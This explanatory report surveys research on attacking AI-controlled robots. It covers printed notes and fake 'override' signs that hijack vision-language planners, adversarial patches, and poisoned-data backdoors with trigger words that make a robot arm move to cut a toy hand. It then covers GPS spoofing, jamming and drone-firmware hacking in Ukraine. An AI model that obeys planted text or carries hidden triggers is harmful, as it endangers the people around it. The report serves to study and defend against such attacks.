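Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, describe signs that work even if the attacker does not know what the user has asked the robot to do. They choose the wording in advance and place the sign where the model is likely to attend to it. In a small preliminary test, models were more likely to follow text that addressed them by a name they had been given. Across ten models, the attack succeeded in 70% to 98% of simulated cases, and in more than 80% of tests with a camera on a real ground vehicle, including tests with poor light and motion blur.

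### Notes on a sorting table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) in Singapore ran the most systematic test of simple notes, reported in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They set up a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a robot arm that was supposed to put a fruit in the blue basket. They wrote 20 notes meant to make it do something else, and photographed each one in three arrangements of the table. They gave the photographs to three VLMs with three versions of the command, ten times each. The arm never moved, so the results cover only the VLMs' plans.

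GPT-4o followed the notes in 27.0% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. A note reading "Have a nice day!" never caused an error. The rates may be different for newer models.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as "Default fruit basket", never worked. Notes made to look authoritative, such as a fake safety protocol or operator's override, worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes that only contradicted the command worked in 20% to 47% of trials on the same two models.

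A more detailed command made the robot easier to mislead. Notes that tried to replace the sorting rule with another one never worked when the command only named a basket, but they succeeded in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o when the command explained the rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating the rule gave the notes something to overwrite.

The models had detected the conflict. In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation of its plan mentioned the note. A defence therefore has to change how much weight a model gives to the writing it sees.

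Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate mainly to inattention. By their own figures, Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks, or about 345 trials, and obeyed in about 90. This contradicts their statement that it obeyed whenever it mentioned a note. Qwen obeyed in about a fifth of the trials in which it mentioned the note, and GPT-4o in about three-quarters. Qwen did overlook many notes, but it also seems to have been better than GPT-4o at rejecting those it noticed.

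### Three defences, and why robots still need to read

The Singapore researchers then repeated the trials with three simple defences. The first added an instruction to ignore any text in the scene. The second asked the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the finished plan matched the original command. The third used a text-recognition program to find writing in the photograph and cover it with a plain colour before the VLM received the image.

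| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction is the easiest defence to add but the least dependable. Even with the most detailed command, GPT-4o obeyed two of the notes every time. The second check can also fail, because the checking model receives the same photograph and can read the same note. Covering the text stopped every attack, but the tests did not include notes adapted to get past it. An attacker could look for lettering that a VLM can read and the text-recognition program misses.

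None of the defences reduced the robot's success at sorting fruit, which doesn't require reading. But a warehouse robot has to read shelf labels, and a robot that handles medicine has to read the packet. Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already have trouble with road workers who direct traffic using signs. If a car ignored all writing as a defence against false signs, it could drive past a real warning.

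Accepting instructions only from known people can work in a private home, where the household is small and fixed. It fails on a public street or in a disaster area, where a stranger may have a good reason to redirect a robot. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction suits its task and surroundings. That is a sensible aim, but they offer no method for achieving it.

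Some tasks allow a simpler safeguard. If the operator has named the blue basket, an ordinary program can reject any plan that ends at another basket, whatever the VLM has read. Meta's password tool lacked this kind of check. Such a check doesn't help a drone that has to work out for itself which roof is safe.

A note seen by one robot can also affect others that share its planner. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied simulated kitchen robots whose observations all went into a single request to one language model. Text planted in one robot's observations could change what its teammates did, because the model processed everything together. Giving each robot a separate request reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The researchers typed the hostile text straight into the observations, so attacks would probably succeed less often through a real camera that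 sometimes misreads signs.

### A printed patch in front of a real arm

VLAs are also vulnerable to adversarial patches, printed patterns like those researchers have stuck on road signs. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested an 18 cm square patch on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a freely available model. They mounted the patch in the workspace, facing the overhead camera.

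The arm put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 attempts without the patch and in 12% with it. In a second task, moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another, its success rate fell from 58% to 8%.

The method first finds the part of the image that the model weights most heavily when it processes the instruction. It places the patch there and adjusts the pattern to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction. It also adjusts the pattern to push the arm in the direction that bends its path most sharply, so that the arm overshoots and has to keep correcting itself.

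The attacker needs information from inside the model, such as its attention values, which is easy to get for OpenVLA but much harder for a model that its maker keeps secret. The attacker also needs camera images from the start of a run, along with the arm's positions and movements. In simulation, the arm failed in 59% of runs when the attacker had 10 images and in 81% with 30. These figures include failures that would have happened anyway. Printing and mounting a patch during a run is difficult, so the attack seems most practical against a robot that repeats the same job.

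Two simple defences, blurring the image and compressing it, made almost no difference in simulation. The failure rate stayed at about 80%.

The test on the real arm compared the patch with no patch, but not with an ordinary picture of the same size. Any unfamiliar object in view might confuse a VLA, so the carefully chosen pattern may not have caused all of the drop.

### Do patches work on other models?

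Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did include such a comparison in *One Patch, Many Policies*, though in simulation. They designed a patch with full access to one model, FastWAM, then used it unchanged on four others. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are "world action models", which also learn to predict how a scene will change. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are VLAs. The table shows how often each model completed its task in 400 runs.

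| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used for the design) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

A random pattern lowered performance by between 7 and 33 percentage points, so distraction alone has an effect. The designed patch lowered it much more, even for models the attacker knew nothing about. Keeping a model secret is therefore weak protection if it resembles one that anyone can download.

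The patch worked best when it lay under the object the robot had to handle. When Liu and colleagues moved it to the middle of the table, π0's success rate rose from 26% to about 50%. An attacker can therefore choose which part of a job fails. In six tasks with two objects, the researchers put the patch under the second object, and the five models together completed 7 of 300 runs. In 90% of the failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly.

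The effect was much weaker in some tasks. In those that test spatial understanding, the four unfamiliar models still succeeded in 44% to 80% of runs. All five models worked in the same set of simulated scenes, so the experiment is good evidence that a patch can transfer between models but doesn't show that a patch designed for one workplace would work in another. Liu and colleagues report that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for this.

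An attacker may not need a similar model. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, designed patches using only the target model's movements in response to their images. Someone who owned the same robot might be able to collect that information. The researchers used an image generator to keep the patches looking like normal pictures, so a person in the room would have less reason to remove them. In simulation, the attack success rate against OpenVLA was 86%, compared with 39.5% for an unaltered picture and 23.5% for no picture.

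Most of these results measure how often robots fail to finish a task, and an arm that fails to pick up a bottle may do no harm. The attack by Han and colleagues is more worrying because it steers the robot towards a movement the attacker chooses. They report doing this repeatedly on a real Franka arm.

### How a trigger gets into a model

Signs and patches have to be in view while the robot is working, whereas a backdoor is already in the model and stays inactive until its trigger appears. Attackers usually plant one through data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the training data. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoors, included an attack on a network that recognizes traffic signs.

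Suppose most training examples pair a request such as "make coffee" with a sensible plan. The attacker adds copies in which the request ends with a made-up word and the plan ends with something harmful. Training then has two goals at once:

minimize the average of L(F(x), y) + the average of L(F(x + τ), y*)

Here F is the model, x is a request, y is the correct plan, τ is the trigger and y* is the attacker's plan. L is again the loss, which measures the model's error. The first part keeps the robot working normally, and the second links the trigger to the harmful action. A made-up word is a good trigger because it almost never appears in an ordinary request, so the two goals hardly interfere with each other.

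*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) applied this to language models that plan household tasks. The attacker can't alter the large model, which runs on a central server. But robot makers often adapt such a model to a particular job by training a "soft prompt", a small set of numbers that the system places in front of every request. The attacker poisons only the soft prompt, by supplying the training examples or gaining access to the training process.

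Seven language models, each tested with two triggers, produced the harmful plan in 97% to 100% of requests that contained a trigger. Without a trigger, the models behaved safely in at least 99.4% of cases. When the researchers ran ordinary plans from five of the models in a household simulator, the poisoned models completed slightly more tasks on average than the clean ones.

Several triggers are harder to find than one, because detection programs often look for a single word with an unusually strong effect. But when Al Nahian and colleagues chose ten triggers the way earlier attacks had, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 72% of the time, which an owner would soon notice. Calculating which words would work best as triggers cut the accidental rate to 2.5%.

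They also demonstrated the attack on a UR5e arm from Universal Robots, mounted on a mobile base. They asked it to serve an apple and added the trigger "herical". The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and moved to cut a toy hand. This shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan, but the demonstration gives no success rate for real robots.

The attacker still has to get the trigger into a request. A backdoor can help even an attacker who can already give the robot orders, because a nonsense word would pass a filter that blocks a request to hurt someone. The trigger doesn't have to be a word. Samarakoon and colleagues mention an earlier attack, TrojanRobot, in which physical patterns set off the hidden behaviour.

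PROTEA, a defence developed at the same university, uses a language model to check whether a plan is safe before the robot carries it out. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because cutting a hand is clearly wrong in a plan to serve an apple, whatever caused it. A plan that does harm through steps that each look normal would be harder to catch, and a VLA produces no written plan to check.

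### A backdoor for bad weather

Some models contain many smaller networks, which gives an attacker more places to hide a backdoor. A "SuperNet" can switch between up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks that share the same stored values. A self-driving car might use a slow but accurate subnetwork when driving slowly in a storm, and a faster one in sunshine.

Because subnetworks share values, poisoning one affects the others, which should make a backdoor easier to find. Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) found in *VillainNet* that even when they trained only one subnetwork on poisoned images, the trigger worked more than half the time in many others. They then adjusted the training for how much each subnetwork differed from the target subnetwork. With this change, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time in the target and hardly ever in most other subnetworks.

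A tester who picks subnetworks at random will probably miss the backdoor at first. If a share q of the subnetworks carry it, the tester has to check 1/q on average to find one. Oygenblik and colleagues report an average of 66 checks, which means about 1.5% of the subnetworks carry the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. That makes testing much more expensive, but a carmaker could probably afford it. It could also start with the subnetworks its cars use in each kind of weather.

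The researchers tested VillainNet on two standard image datasets, one of them of traffic signs, and not on a car. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, claims that the attack gives criminals control of the vehicle, but the experiments don't support that. A misread sign may have no effect on how the car drives, as with stickers on a stop sign.

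### Further training and the training computer

Buyers often retrain a model for their own purposes, but this doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. In *BadNets*, a backdoor in a network for American traffic signs survived retraining for another task, and the trigger still lowered accuracy by 25% on average. That network was much simpler than a modern robot's model, so the result suggests a risk to VLAs but doesn't show what would happen to one.

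If the owner suspects a backdoor, MuTRAP's should be easier to remove than one in a SuperNet. It lies entirely in the soft prompt, so the owner can keep the large model, which the attacker never altered, and train a new prompt on trusted examples. Training a SuperNet can take more than a thousand hours on graphics processors, which is why companies share finished ones and why a buyer would be reluctant to start again.

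Oygenblik and colleagues list three ways to plant their backdoor: publishing a poisoned model for others to use, bribing an employee or being one, and breaking into the training computers. Breaking in requires only ordinary software flaws, which the tools for building robot models also have. LeRobot, a free library from the AI company Hugging Face for training and running such models, has an entry in the catalogue of known flaws, CVE-2026-25874. An intruder on a training computer could alter the training examples or replace the finished model without going near a robot. Fixing the software afterwards would not remove a backdoor from models that the developer had already trained.

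## Drones and false satellite positions: from White Sands to Kyiv

Most drones navigate by radio signals from satellites, so an attacker can mislead one with false signals, without putting anything in front of its camera. Armies already do this on a large scale, while researchers have tested written signs and printed patches mostly in simulation.

### How a receiver works out where it is

Satellite navigation systems such as the American GPS and Europe's Galileo depend on timing. Each satellite continuously broadcasts the time and data about its orbit. A receiver records when the signal arrives, subtracts the time it was sent and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so their signals take roughly 0.07 seconds to reach the ground.

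The satellites carry atomic clocks, but a drone has only a cheap one. Light travels about 300 m in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so a clock that is wrong by one microsecond makes every distance wrong by about 300 m. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, along with its three coordinates, and needs signals from at least four satellites. The apparent distance to satellite i, called the pseudorange, is

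ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c × b

Here x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ are the satellite's, c is the speed of light and b is the amount by which the receiver's clock is fast.

If an attacker delays every signal by one microsecond, all the pseudoranges grow by 300 m. The receiver can account for this by making b one microsecond larger, so its clock is wrong but its position is unaffected.

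To shift the position a receiver calculates, the attacker has to delay the signals by different amounts. For example, a receiver might use one satellite low in the east, one overhead and one low in the west. If the eastern signal arrives on time, the overhead signal a microsecond late and the western signal two microseconds late, the receiver calculates a position 300 m too far east and sets its clock wrong by a microsecond.

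Attackers can imitate civilian GPS signals because they are weak when they reach the ground, use published codes and have a predictable structure, as *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) explains. Military signals use an encrypted code that nobody can generate without the key, but an enemy can still jam them, or record them and rebroadcast them from another place.

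### The test at White Sands

On 19 June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to force a drone towards the ground. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them to the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They set up a transmitter on a hilltop 620 m from the small drone, which was hovering 18 m above the sand (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, *Drone Hack*, 2012).

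The team's equipment tracked the real satellites and produced false signals that matched the real ones at the drone's antenna to within a few metres. Because the false signals were slightly stronger, the receiver began to follow them. The team then gradually moved the false signals away from the real ones, so the receiver had no sudden jump to detect.

The false GPS signals indicated that the drone was rising, so the autopilot made it descend. The drone took its height from an altimeter, not GPS, but the attack still worked because its software used GPS for vertical speed. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting out of control.

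The team showed only short-term control. Under false signals, the autopilot no longer corrects for the drone's real movements, so the attacker has to steer instead. This requires constantly knowing the drone's true position to within metres and predicting how the autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues write that controlling a drone precisely is difficult, though making it crash is not.

They also describe the drone as in its standard configuration. However, *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (Rees, 2012) reports that the drone's maker, Adaptive Flight, had a mode for flying without GPS, which was off during the test. The experiment therefore shows what can happen to a drone that relies on GPS, but not whether the maker's fallback would have prevented it.

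The transmitter cost about $1,000, but its software took four years to develop, according to an account on the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's website. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 academics worldwide could build a similar device with a year's work. They added that a cheap commercial signal simulator would be enough to confuse a drone.

Testifying to Congress a month later, Humphreys recommended requiring non-recreational drones heavier than 18 pounds (8 kg) to resist spoofing (*Taking It to the House*, 2012). The rule would not have covered the White Sands drone, which weighed about 10 pounds.

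### Did Iran capture an American drone this way?

A claim from Iran partly prompted the Texas project. In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone flown by the CIA. It had little visible damage. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* quotes an anonymous engineer who said he was working on the captured aircraft. By his account, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then sent it false GPS positions until it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. He said its underside was damaged because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres.

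American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith also doubted the claim. Shepard and colleagues call it highly questionable because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. But they mention other experts' suggestion that, if the drone was programmed to switch to civilian GPS when it lost the military signals, Iran could have jammed those signals and imitated the civilian ones.

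Nobody outside the two governments knows whether the RQ-170 had such a fallback. The White Sands test makes the spoofing claim somewhat more plausible, but it involved a hovering civilian drone whose position the team knew. Iran would have had to track a stealth aircraft and land it. The public evidence for spoofing is still one anonymous interview. The drone's damaged underside is weak evidence, since any rough landing could have caused it. But the officials who blamed a malfunction did not explain how the drone came down almost intact.

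### Lima and the missiles

Ukraine now uses false satellite signals in its air defence. The company Cascade Systems and a military unit called Night Watch developed Lima, a network of transmitters that at first only jammed satellite navigation. They later made it also send false coordinates that place receivers in Lima, Peru. A stronger version, Lima Quant, has protected Kyiv since August 2025.

The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* reported in April 2026 the claim by Lima's operators that it had stopped 58 of 59 Kinzhals, hypersonic missiles launched from aircraft. Night Watch's commander, known as Alkhimyk ("the Alchemist"), said that Lima also sends receivers false technical data, which they keep using after leaving the area. He did not specify the data, but false satellite orbits would have this effect, because the receiver would calculate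 its position from the wrong values of xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ.

By November the commander's count had changed. UA.News' *Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Unit "Lima" Jams GPS Signals*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that of 62 Kinzhals launched into areas covered by Lima Quant, 33 exploded in the air and the rest missed their targets. In April's count one got through, so the two counts conflict unless they cover different areas. Cascade also says the system helped divert more than 10,000 drones and 30 cruise missiles in the first three months of 2026. The New York Times could not confirm the figures, according to TechRadar's *No bullets, no interceptors*.

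The figure of 58 out of 59 has some outside support. The head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's Land Forces confirmed it, though he is not a neutral observer. Ukraine's Air Force also recorded missiles that failed to reach their targets. These records are good evidence that the missiles missed, but not that Lima was the cause.

Ukraine does not publish how many missiles and drones fall because of interference and how many break down, and the two can be hard to tell apart, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in October 2026. Night Watch says a false signal made one Kinzhal turn so sharply at high speed that it broke up, but a structural fault could leave similar wreckage. Comparing how often the same type of missile fails inside and outside Lima's range would help distinguish the two causes, but the public record lacks enough detail for that.

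### How many drones go astray?

Estimates for drones are more consistent, and most fall between 40% and just over half. UAWire's *Ukrainian Forces use GPS spoofing to redirect Russian drones to Belarus* reports that Ukraine diverted 95 of 188 drones in one attack in November 2024 and that 17 drones entered Belarus. The next night, 48 of 89 disappeared from radar, according to Romanenko's *Ukraine's defence downs 36 UAVs, 5 fly back towards Russia* (2024). In April 2026 Reuters put the share at nearly half on some nights, according to Centrum.cz's *Kyjev shání výrobce ruského modulu Susanin*. The presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov put it at about 40% for attacks on Kyiv in early autumn 2026.

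These numbers all come from the Ukrainian side or depend on its reports. The Air Force said interference "likely" caused the 48 disappearances, but a drone that had run out of fuel would also vanish from radar. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives a higher figure for the last full week of November 2026, but it counts drones that Ukraine shot down as well as those it suppressed electronically, so it does not measure electronic suppression alone.

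A diverted drone still carries its explosives and may come down on a house. When asked to respond to claims that interference had sent drones into residential buildings, Beskrestnov said specialists have to investigate each crash separately, according to UNN's *New technologies in Russian drones* (2026). The Wall Street Journal report confirms that interference can unintentionally send a weapon into a civilian area.

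### Phones, aircraft and ships

Lima's signals also reach every civilian receiver within range. Taxi apps in Kyiv plot routes through South America, and one estimated a journey of 12,276 minutes, or more than eight days. A BMW displayed an oil-change reminder because it had calculated a trip of about 10,000 km from Peru. People have gone back to paper maps. Ukrainian officers say that Lima sometimes disrupts their own drones.

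Earlier interference had subtler effects. The Record's *Ukrainian military's anti-drone GPS spoofing spills into civilians' phones* quotes a woman whose phone, in October 2024, placed her in Belarus and showed the time as an hour ahead. Belarus was in a different time zone, so the phone had probably adjusted its clock to the false location.

Interference is more dangerous for an aircraft than for a taxi app. Semafor's *Military GPS jamming is causing havoc in Europe and the Middle East* (2024) cites European air traffic control as saying that interference rose 2,000% between 2018 and 2021, before the full-scale war in Ukraine. It also reports that almost 40 million people had unreliable signals for at least half of the six months before May 2024. Humphreys warned Congress in 2012 that spoofing could also endanger ships. Crews can check a satellite position against radar or landmarks, but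 only if they have a reason to doubt it.

### Antennas that cancel a direction

Russia counters jamming mainly with antenna arrays, the best known of which is Kometa. Each array combines several small antennas so that signals from some directions cancel out.

A simplified array has two antennas 9.5 cm apart, which is half the wavelength of the main GPS signal. A jamming signal travelling along the line between them reaches the second antenna half a wave later than the first. When the processor adds the signals from the two antennas, the peaks of one meet the troughs of the other and the jamming cancels out. A signal from a satellite directly overhead reaches both antennas at the same time, so the addition makes it stronger. The processor can cancel jamming from other directions by adjusting the timing of the signals before it adds them.

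In the basic design, an array of n antennas can cancel signals from n − 1 directions, so defenders need many transmitters spread over a wide area. As Ukraine updated Lima, Russia expanded its arrays from 4 antennas to 8, 16 and then 32. Alkhimyk says that Chinese developers also found mathematical methods for cancelling signals from more transmitters than an array has antennas. He says that Lima Quant hides the direction of its signals from the array, and that 32 stations are therefore enough to cut a Kinzhal off from its satellites.

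Ukrainian military intelligence says Russian arms makers ordered well over 100,000 Kometa units this year and has identified 37 foreign electronic components in them, according to UA.News' *The Main Intelligence Directorate (GUR) has uncovered foreign components*. Russia's reliance on foreign chips may slow production, and The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) reports that export controls have already caused supply problems.

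### Signed satellite messages

An antenna array filters signals by direction, and authentication lets a receiver check who sent them. Galileo has offered the public an authentication service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), since July 2025.

Each satellite adds a short code to its message, calculated from the message and a secret key, and reveals the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver then checks that the key produces the same code and belongs to a chain that Galileo has digitally signed. A forger who waits for the key is too late, because the satellites have moved on to the next one. The receiver needs a roughly correct clock, since otherwise it might accept a message forged with an old key.

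OSNMA would let receivers detect false orbit data, but it doesn't prove when a signal should have arrived. An attacker can record genuine messages and rebroadcast them with different delays, and every authentication code will still be valid. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists authenticated signals as a defence against all types of spoofing, which overstates the protection from a system that signs only the message. Shepard and colleagues preferred to put the signature in the code that receivers use for timing, which is harder to copy in advance. Neither method helps against jamming.

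Receivers can also look for physical signs of forgery. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* proposes comparing signal strengths as the antenna turns. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so each signal changes differently, whereas signals from a single false transmitter get stronger or weaker together. A network of many transmitters, such as Lima, would probably be harder to detect this way.

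### Flying on without satellites

Inertial navigation uses no outside signals, so nobody can jam it. Sensors measure the drone's acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up the movements from the last known position. Measurement errors add up too. A constant error a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½ × a × t² after time t. If a is 0.001 m/s², the estimated position is off by about 2 m after one minute and 180 m after ten.

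That is too inaccurate for hitting a particular building but not for hitting a city, so interference can protect a chosen target and still leave the people around it in danger. By December 2026 Ukraine had covered Kyiv with interference against satellite navigation and the radio links of remotely controlled drones. Russia then relied on drones that used their own sensors to fly on from their last good position. In UNN's *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system*, Beskrestnov describes the resulting attacks as almost "at random". *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* (Dima, 2026) reports that attacks on the capital that week killed at least 32 people.

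To correct the drift, Russia is fitting some of its faster drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, with a camera system called Susanin. Before launch, technicians load pictures of the ground along the route. In flight, the camera photographs the terrain, and the computer looks for the place in the stored pictures that matches best. American Tomahawk cruise missiles have long used the same idea, and Ukraine has similar systems. Beskrestnov says ordinary Google satellite images are enough for basic navigation.

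Susanin is less accurate than satellite navigation and serves as a backup. It works worse at night, and changes in season or shadow length can disrupt the match, according to UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous* (2026). TSN's *Дрони навчились обходити українську РЕБ* (2026) also lists cloud, rain and fog as problems, and notes that the system suits only fixed targets chosen in advance.

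Price is unlikely to stop the spread of optical navigation. UNN's *Insensitive to electronic warfare, but dependent on databases* quotes an aviation expert who puts the modules at several thousand to $20,000 each, while TSN prices a Geran-4 at $50,000 to $70,000. Russia still needs up-to-date pictures of the terrain, which its reconnaissance drones collect daily. Beskrestnov expects Russia to launch large numbers of cheap cruise missiles with optical navigation in 2027.

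A backup helps only if the drone switches to it in time. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian weapons can navigate in several ways but default to satellites whenever a signal is available. A jammed drone can detect that it has lost the signal, but a drone that accepts a false one may ignore its better sensors, as the Hornet Mini did at White Sands when its software relied on a false vertical speed. Designers can program the computer to reject satellite positions that contradict the camera and inertial sensors. An attacker can then try to shift the false position slowly enough to stay within the error the computer allows, although regularly checking the drone's position against the ground below makes this much harder.

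## The drone war in Ukraine: control links, firmware and factories

False satellite positions work against drones that fly a programmed route, but most drones in the war in Ukraine are smaller FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Ukraine alone will produce more than 7 million of them in 2026, according to the drone maker Yaroslav Azhnyuk, quoted in Kakissis's *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (2026). Drones of all kinds cause 70% to 80% of casualties on both sides, according to Shekhovtsov's *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*. Both armies therefore try to cut the link between pilot and drone, and hackers have attacked the servers and factories that supply the drones.

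### Drowning out the pilot

An FPV drone needs two radio links, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that carries video back. A jammer sends noise on the same frequencies, and it succeeds if the noise is strong enough compared with the real signal at the receiver. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful, the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is

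J/S = (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

A drone 10 km from its pilot and 1 km from a jammer receives noise 100 times as strong as the commands. The ratio increases as the drone approaches a defended target, and hills or buildings may block the pilot's signal when the drone descends. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former Ukrainian drone pilot, says in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact.

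Designers have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact with its pilot. Some drones fly on, and others return to the last place where they had a good signal. Returning can save the drone, but it is predictable, so defenders can exploit it. An officer known as Secret, whose unit helps protect Kyiv, told The Kyiv Independent that his soldiers jam a drone until it turns back, then stop jamming so that it regains the signal and comes forward again. By repeating this, they can keep it circling until it runs out of fuel.

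Secret's unit has also impersonated Russian pilots. For a time, it sent their drones a command to reconnect, which made them drop the real controller, fail to find another and fall to the ground. The drones presumably did not check who had sent the command, a weakness they share with a car's CAN bus. Authentication would stop false commands but would not prevent jamming with noise.

These methods don't last long. Secret says that a change in Russian software or hardware can suddenly leave his unit unable to bring down a type of drone. Pilots on both sides have moved their video to higher frequencies, some above the range his equipment covers. He once waited 10 or 11 months for 12 new devices when he needed about 150. Russia has also fitted long-range drones with mesh radios, which can relay signals between drones. Actualno.com reported that about 30 drones with mesh radios and other means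 of steering in flight attacked the Kyiv region one morning in March 2026, and that the Ukrainian Air Force said it shot down almost all of them.

It is hard to determine how many drones jamming stops. Ukraine's estimates of 40% to just over half are for long-range drones, which it disrupts mainly with false satellite signals. For FPV drones, the closest figure is the share that hit their target. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) puts it at 10% to 20%, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Jamming doesn't explain all the misses, since CSIS also blames a shortage of skilled pilots.

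### The servers behind the 1001 firmware

Both armies also fly consumer drones from DJI, although the company opposes military use and has stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine. Zeniewski notes in *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security* that most consumer drones have only rudimentary security. DJI's software also restricts where its drones can fly. A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front wrote replacement firmware, known as 1001, that turns off the identification signal DJI drones broadcast, removes limits on height and distance, and allows flight without GPS so that false positions can't mislead the drone.

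Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* describes how the group distributed the 1001 firmware. Users took their drones to a service centre, where staff installed it from a special laptop that apparently received updates from the group's servers. Russia had more than 400 such centres by August 2024. The group seems to have chosen this system to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians. But anyone who got into the servers could disrupt every centre at once, much as a flaw in a carmaker's servers exposes every customer.

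In July 2025 unidentified attackers broke in, displayed a false message on the laptops and turned off the servers. The group then told the centres to disconnect their laptops, which halted installation.

The attack did not affect drones that already had the firmware, and nobody took control of any in flight. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the developers considered the risk of planted code "extremely low". Shakirov writes that they later checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. Only the developers vouch for this, and they checked only that week's installations. Still, someone who had secretly altered the firmware would have had little reason to announce the break-in on every laptop.

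Shakirov estimates the damage from the group's totals. The group claimed in August 2024 that it had converted 100,000 drones, and its total rose to 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May, an increase of 500 to 560 a day. A week's pause would therefore have delayed at most about 3,900 conversions. The real number was probably lower, because 1001 is not the only way to modify a DJI drone, and the analyst Sam Bendett had questioned one of the group's earlier totals as impossible to verify. It is unclear whether soldiers at the front noticed the pause, because its length is unknown.

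Nobody had claimed the attack when Shakirov wrote, but he guessed that Ukrainian military intelligence was responsible. The agency and the volunteer IT Army of Ukraine had taken credit for disrupting another Russian firmware project in February 2024. In 2022 Kyiv accused Russian hackers of a similar attempt, using information-stealing malware against Delta, the system that combines data from Ukraine's drones, satellites and cameras. Ukrainian officials said they had stopped the attack while it was still being prepared.

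### Malware in captured drones

Soldiers who capture an enemy drone can study it or load new firmware and fly it themselves. Ukraine has planted malware in some of its drones to prevent this, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine's Trojan horse drones expose Russian operators after capture*, which summarizes a Forbes article. The malware is supposed to burn out the drone's USB port, block new firmware, or take over a reused drone and reveal its new pilot's location.

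The evidence for the malware is one video on social media and a Reddit post that describes it. Neither is a technical examination of the code, and the post does not show how many drones carried it. The claim that the malware blocks new firmware is plausible, because makers of ordinary electronics do this too. Revealing the new pilot's position would be much harder, because the drone would have to locate the pilot and send that position to somebody. Nobody has published a case in which this happened. Russian soldiers may become more cautious about plugging in captured drones even if the malware is rare.

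### The attack on Gaskar

In July 2025, hackers also attacked the manufacturer Gaskar Integration, a large supplier of drones to the Russian military. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian hackers paralyze operations of major Russian drone manufacturer* attributes the attack to two groups, BO Team and the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, with help from Ukrainian military intelligence.

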